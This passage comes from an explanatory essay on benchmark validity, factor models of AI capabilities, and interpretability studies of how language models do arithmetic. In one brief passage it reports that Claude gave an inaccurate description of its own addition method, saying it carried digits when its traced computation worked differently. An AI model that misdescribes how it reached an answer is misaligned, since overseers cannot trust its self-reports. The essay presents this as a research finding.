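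b = 0.5 × number of carries + 0.1 × number of digits

Anyone can count the carries in an untried sum, so the explanation gives a prediction for that sum, but the prediction will be good only if the explanation uses the right features.

### Construct validity and factors

Social scientists use "construct" for something they cannot measure directly, such as mathematical ability. Kearns explains that they look for two patterns in the scores to show that a set of tests measures a construct. Models that do well on one mathematics benchmark should tend to do well on the others (convergent validity). Scores on mathematics benchmarks should also correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on other subjects, such as geography (discriminant validity). If every benchmark correlated equally with every other, the scores would give no reason to believe in a separate mathematical ability.

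Freiesleben and Zezulka describe two views of validity, which they consider complementary. On one, a test is valid if the ability it is meant to measure causes the scores. On the other, validity is a property of a conclusion drawn from the scores, and depends on the assumptions behind that conclusion. On this second view, the same arithmetic benchmark could be valid for ranking models but not for predicting their errors at a till.

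A factor model is the usual way to look for such patterns across many benchmarks:

x = Lf + e

The list x contains one model's scores on all the benchmarks, and f contains its levels on a smaller number of factors. The loadings, L, are weights that connect each factor to each benchmark. The errors, e, cover whatever is specific to one benchmark, such as confusing instructions. Suppose an algebra test has a loading of 0.8 on one factor and 0.1 on another, and a model is 1.5 standard deviations above average on the first and 1 below average on the second. Its expected algebra score is 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.1 standard deviations above average.

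A computer estimates the loadings and the factor levels together from the scores of many models, and researchers then name the factors. Researchers have not agreed on how many factors there are. Burnell and colleagues found three in the scores of 29 models, Ilić and Gignac found a dominant general factor in the scores of 591, and Maimon and colleagues found eight in the scores of 60. According to *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), the number depends as much on the rule for when to stop adding factors as on the data.

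### Ability or size?

Larger models tend to do better at nearly everything, so a factor that looks like general ability may only reflect size. Kearns examined this with 4,395 openly available models and 19 tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, including Web of Lies. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the tasks' shared variance, and larger models tended to score higher on it.

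Kearns therefore proposed a "structured capabilities model", in which an AI model's size influences its abilities and its abilities influence its scores. It also stretches the score scale near guessing level and near 100%, much as item response theory does. This produced three substantial factors, which account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. The change of scale seems to have broken up the dominant factor, because a version with the stretched scale and no information about size gave almost the same result (41%, 37% and 14%). Kearns concludes instead that the dominant factor was a stand-in for size.

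To test predictions, Kearns left out each task in turn, estimated the models' abilities from the other 18, and used those estimates to predict scores on the missing task. One rival method used principal components, which resemble factors but don't account for errors specific to one benchmark. Another used only the models' size. The table gives the average squared error on the stretched scale, where lower is better. The last column leaves out Temporal Sequences, the task on which all three methods did worst.

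| Method | All 19 tasks | Without Temporal Sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.16 | 0.89 |
| Principal components | 1.47 | 0.99 |
| Size alone | 3.56 | 2.35 |

Scores on other tasks are clearly a better basis for prediction than model size alone. The evidence that structured capabilities predict better than principal components is weak. They did better on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from one task, Temporal Sequences.

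Kearns used the lowest 80% of the scores on the missing task to work out how it depended on the abilities, and then predicted the top 20%. The method therefore only predicts how strong models will do on a task that weaker ones have already attempted. The scores also came from a leaderboard that took each model's most probable option letter as its answer, so none of the models could reason first. Predictions from these abilities could therefore be badly wrong for a model that is allowed to reason, as PaLM's results on Web of Lies suggest.

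### When two tests of validity disagree

Zhu asked whether benchmarks that imitate paid work, such as GDPval, measure anything that other benchmarks don't. The data came from a public leaderboard in July 2026, where 96 model configurations (each a model at a particular reasoning setting) had scores on the same 12 benchmarks. Zhu classed four of these benchmarks as economic.

Zhu ran a structural test of discriminant validity, which checked whether the four economic benchmarks formed a factor of their own. Newer models do better on most benchmarks, so Zhu first adjusted the scores for release date. By the rule Zhu had fixed in advance, the data supported only one factor, so the economic benchmarks did not form a separate one.

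Zhu got a different result when predicting each economic benchmark from the other 11, summarised either as a single average or as three factors. The average explained 77% of the variance in the economic scores and the three factors explained 81%, a small but statistically significant improvement. The improvement disappeared with prediction methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall.

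Zhu attributes the disagreement to the tests' different standards. To count as real, a second factor had to be stronger than one that random data would often produce, which is hard to show with only 96 configurations. A slight improvement in prediction is much easier to detect.

The results conflict less than they seem to. Using three factors also improved the predictions for the eight other benchmarks, by slightly more on average. The results therefore show that one number is too few to summarise a model, but not that economic benchmarks measure a separate ability. Zhu accepts this, and notes that a sharper test would have been to predict the economic benchmarks without using any of them as predictors. Both tests also use only scores from the leaderboard, so they do not show how well any of the scores predict paid work.

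### Rating what a task demands

Zhou and colleagues wrote scales for 18 kinds of task demand, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, and how unusual an item is. Each scale runs from 0 to "5+", with a description and examples for every level. GPT-4o then used the scales to rate 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people.

A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. One small DeepSeek model had an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. A typical problem from GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, demands only level 2 in quantitative reasoning and level 1 in logical reasoning. The model solved 90.5% of GSM8K but 13.3% of a set of olympiad problems whose demands were around 4 or 5.

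The 2025 preprint by Zhou and colleagues, which has the same title, explains why one scale measures the volume of work. An exercise with ten easy sums, marked right only if every answer is right, is harder than a single sum but needs no more mathematical skill. A model that gets each sum right 98% of the time would pass 82% of such exercises.

The ratings also provide a way to check construct validity without comparing models. Zhou and colleagues looked at whether each benchmark had a good range of the demands it was supposed to test and low levels of other demands. None of the benchmarks did well on both. MedCalcBench, for example, is meant to test medical calculation, but it mainly tested whether a model could pay attention to all the information supplied.

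Zhou and colleagues trained a program for each of 15 models to predict from an item's ratings whether the model would get the item right. They measured how often the program gave a higher chance of success to an item the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 50%. The programs scored 84% on new items from familiar tasks, 81% on tasks left out of their training, and 75% on whole benchmarks left out. A Llama model trained on the text of the questions instead of the ratings did equally well on familiar tasks, but scored 79% on new tasks and much lower on new benchmarks.

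Unlike ordinary item response theory, this method can predict results on an item that no model has answered. Its predictions are still far from certain, and are worst for the benchmarks least like those already tried. Zhou and colleagues attribute this decline in accuracy partly to benchmarks that combine demands in ways the program had not seen, and partly to a shortage of very hard items. The most accurate of the 15 models was OpenAI's o1, which is now old.

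The method also makes the same prediction for any two items with the same ratings. In *Humanity's First Exam*, the four versions of a task would probably receive nearly identical ratings, because their writers kept the logic and difficulty the same. Yet models often solved three versions every time and failed the fourth. The ratings might help predict how often this happens, but not which version a model will fail.

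### Differences between models and capacities within one

The main objection to factor models is that a factor describes how AI models differ, and may not correspond to anything inside any one of them. Suppose researchers gave reading tests to children aged 4 to 12 and measured their feet. Older children read better and have bigger feet, so a factor analysis would find a strong factor behind both, even though no capacity inside a child produces both reading ability and foot size.

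A real capacity can also fail to appear as a factor. If every model in a sample adds four-digit numbers perfectly, their addition scores do not vary, so a factor analysis cannot detect the ability. *ADeLe: Why It Matters and Why the AI Community Should Adopt It* makes this point. A capability that most models share, or that most lack, will not show up. The factors may therefore change with each generation of models, whereas the abilities that psychologists find in people are fairly stable.

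*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) contrasts two ways of understanding capabilities, as factors and as computations inside a model. It warns that treating a factor as a capability can mislead developers about their models. Kearns likewise does not claim that the factors cause the scores, and suggests that researchers could test whether they do by changing the relevant parts of a network.

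Someone who only wants to predict scores could still use foot size, which would be quite a good predictor of reading in a new group of children of mixed ages. But it would be useless for a group of eight-year-olds, and having bigger feet would not make a child read better. Similarly, a factor may predict the scores of models built like those already tested but fail for a model built differently. For example, the models that Shibaev and colleagues tested had improved greatly on SWE-bench Verified without becoming better at programming in general.

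### A small network that adds on a clock

Looking inside a network avoids this objection because it examines how one particular system works. In the clearest example, from 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a tiny network did addition modulo 113. This is addition on a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 makes 37. They trained the network on about 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It first memorised those pairs, but with further training it learned to answer the others as well.

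The network converts each number a into an angle wa, where w is a multiple of 2π/113, and represents the angle by its cosine and sine. It then combines the two numbers using formulas from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

It uses these to give every possible answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)). The cosine has its highest value, 1, when c is the right answer. With w equal to 2π/113, it is 0.998 for an answer that is off by one, which is too close to 1. The network widens the gap by adding up the scores for several values of w. The right answer gets the full score for each of them, while every wrong answer gets a much lower score for at least some.

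The formulas hold for all numbers, so this explanation gives a reason to expect right answers on pairs outside the training data. It could also rule out a quus-like exception, since the network would need some extra part to treat certain numbers differently. A tester can check the prediction by trying all 12,769 pairs. But the explanation supports no prediction about 113 + 1, because the network cannot take 113 as an input. It also may not apply to other networks, since Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that small changes in a network's design could lead it to learn a different method for the same task.

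### Language models that add by many partial rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four general language models do ordinary arithmetic, concentrating on Llama 3 8B. They used bare prompts such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers and answers up to 1,000, each of which this model encodes as a single token.

To find the parts that matter, researchers ran the model on one problem, replaced one part's activity with its activity on a different problem, and measured how the answer changed. When they held everything else at its average activity, the parts they had identified were enough to reproduce 96% of the model's performance. Only about 1.5% of the neurons (the network's individual units) in the later layers were needed.

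Most of these neurons followed simple rules. One became active in subtractions whose answer lay between 150 and 180, and raised the probability of every number in that range. Others responded to features such as whether the first number was even. No single rule gives the answer, but several together can. If one rule raises the probability of answers from 150 to 180, another of answers ending in 8, and a third of answers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, then 158 is the only number that all three make more likely. Nikankin and colleagues call this collection of rules a "bag of heuristics".

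The researchers tested the explanation by switching off all the neurons that followed a given rule. Accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems the rule covered, and by less on other problems. In a model called Pythia, switching off 25 relevant neurons in each layer was enough to bring accuracy close to zero.

These rules give some reason to expect success on untried problems within the same range, since each rule covers many of them. But a rule for answers between 150 and 180 does not apply to 4817 + 396. The explanation is also little use for predicting which problems the model will get wrong. Nikankin and colleagues expected failures where fewer rules applied, but on average more rules applied to the problems the model failed than to those it solved. In the failures, the rules just gave slightly less support to the right answer.

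*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) gives a simpler account of how three mid-sized models add. It reports that they represent numbers on a helix, which combines a position along a line with positions on several circles, and add by combining angles much as the clock network does. Nikankin and colleagues also studied one of the three models, GPT-J. The two accounts may be partly compatible, because Nikankin and colleagues regard such features as one part of a larger mechanism, but they lead to different predictions. If a model mainly combines angles, its accuracy should be fairly even across the range of inputs, whereas a model that uses a patchwork of rules could fail on inputs anywhere in that range.

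### How a Claude model adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two main routes that work in parallel. One estimates that the answer is somewhere near 92. The other uses the last digits of the two numbers, as if looking up 6 + 9 in a table, to find that the answer must end in 5. The model combines the two results to get 95.

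This supports specific predictions about other two-digit sums. The model should get the last digit right whenever one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, because the same part of the network handles all such pairs. Its wrong answers should often be off by exactly ten, because an inaccurate estimate of the sum can lead it to the wrong tens digit. For example, an estimate of 92 is nearer to 95 than to 85, but an estimate of 89 would be nearer to 85.

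The same reasoning suggests that the method will fail on long numbers. The model can choose between answers ten apart only if its estimate is within about 5 of the true total. That allows an error of several per cent for two-digit sums, but twenty-digit sums would require an almost exact estimate. To add numbers that long correctly, the model would have to combine the routes in some other way or use a different method.

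Asking a model how it works can't replace examining its internal computation. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

### From short sums to long ones

Adding long numbers is especially hard for a model that answers immediately, because it writes the leftmost digits first and carries come from the right. The sum 444,555 + 555,444 is 999,999, but changing the first number to 444,556 makes it 1,000,000, so the first digit of the answer depends on the last digit of the first number. Some of the checkpoints described earlier did badly on sums that only looked as if they had a long chain of carries. They may have relied on how the digits looked instead of following the carries.

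The shopkeeper and the engineer disagreed about whether success on short sums was a reason to expect success on twenty-digit ones. Evidence about how models work internally supports the engineer's worry, at least for small models that answer at once, because their methods for short sums would not extend to long ones. Bie and colleagues also found that most of the 2025 models they tested made a noticeable share of mistakes at 20 digits, which is consistent with the worry. But in Mohsenvand's test in October 2026, the three strongest models made no mistakes on sums of up to 100 digits, so a prediction of failure based on the mechanisms found in older models would have been wrong for these three.

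The likely reason is that these models write out their working. Some of Gemini 4 Argon's replies to thousand-digit sums were so long that they ran out of tokens. A model that works through a long sum column by column needs only to add two digits and a carry at each step, and even a patchwork of rules could do that reliably. If it gets each step right with probability r, independently of the others, then

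P(n-digit sum correct) = r^n

This explanation can be tested on longer sums. GPT-6.1 Sol got 18 of 20 sums right at 300 digits. If r^300 is 0.9, then r^1000 is about 0.70, so it should have got about 14 of 20 right at 1,000 digits, but it got 19. With only 20 sums at each length, the score of 18 may have been slightly low by chance, or the model may check its work and correct its slips. A token limit like the one that stopped Gemini 4 Argon would cause a sudden drop beyond a certain length, which estimates of r from shorter sums could not predict.

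### How far an explanation reaches

Explanations of large models leave a lot out. The Anthropic researchers said their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even the 96% figure from Nikankin and colleagues is an average, taken only over problems that the model had solved. It measures how well the parts they found reproduce the model's support for the right answer. If the remaining 4% matters mostly on unusual problems, it could cause many of the failures that a tester wants to predict.

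A mechanism may also stop operating when the input changes. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45% of the neurons important for each arithmetic operation were not important for the other three. They add that models that read numbers one digit at a time might work quite differently. An explanation based on sums presented alone may therefore not apply to the same sums in a customer's email, where the model might rely on other parts of the network.

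Researchers can check this by looking for the same activity on the new kind of input. The Anthropic team did so for the part of Claude that adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. That part was also active when Claude had to predict the year in a reference to a scientific journal article, although the text contained no explicit addition problem. The journal had started in 1960 and the volume number was 36, so adding 36 to 1959 gave the right year, 1995.
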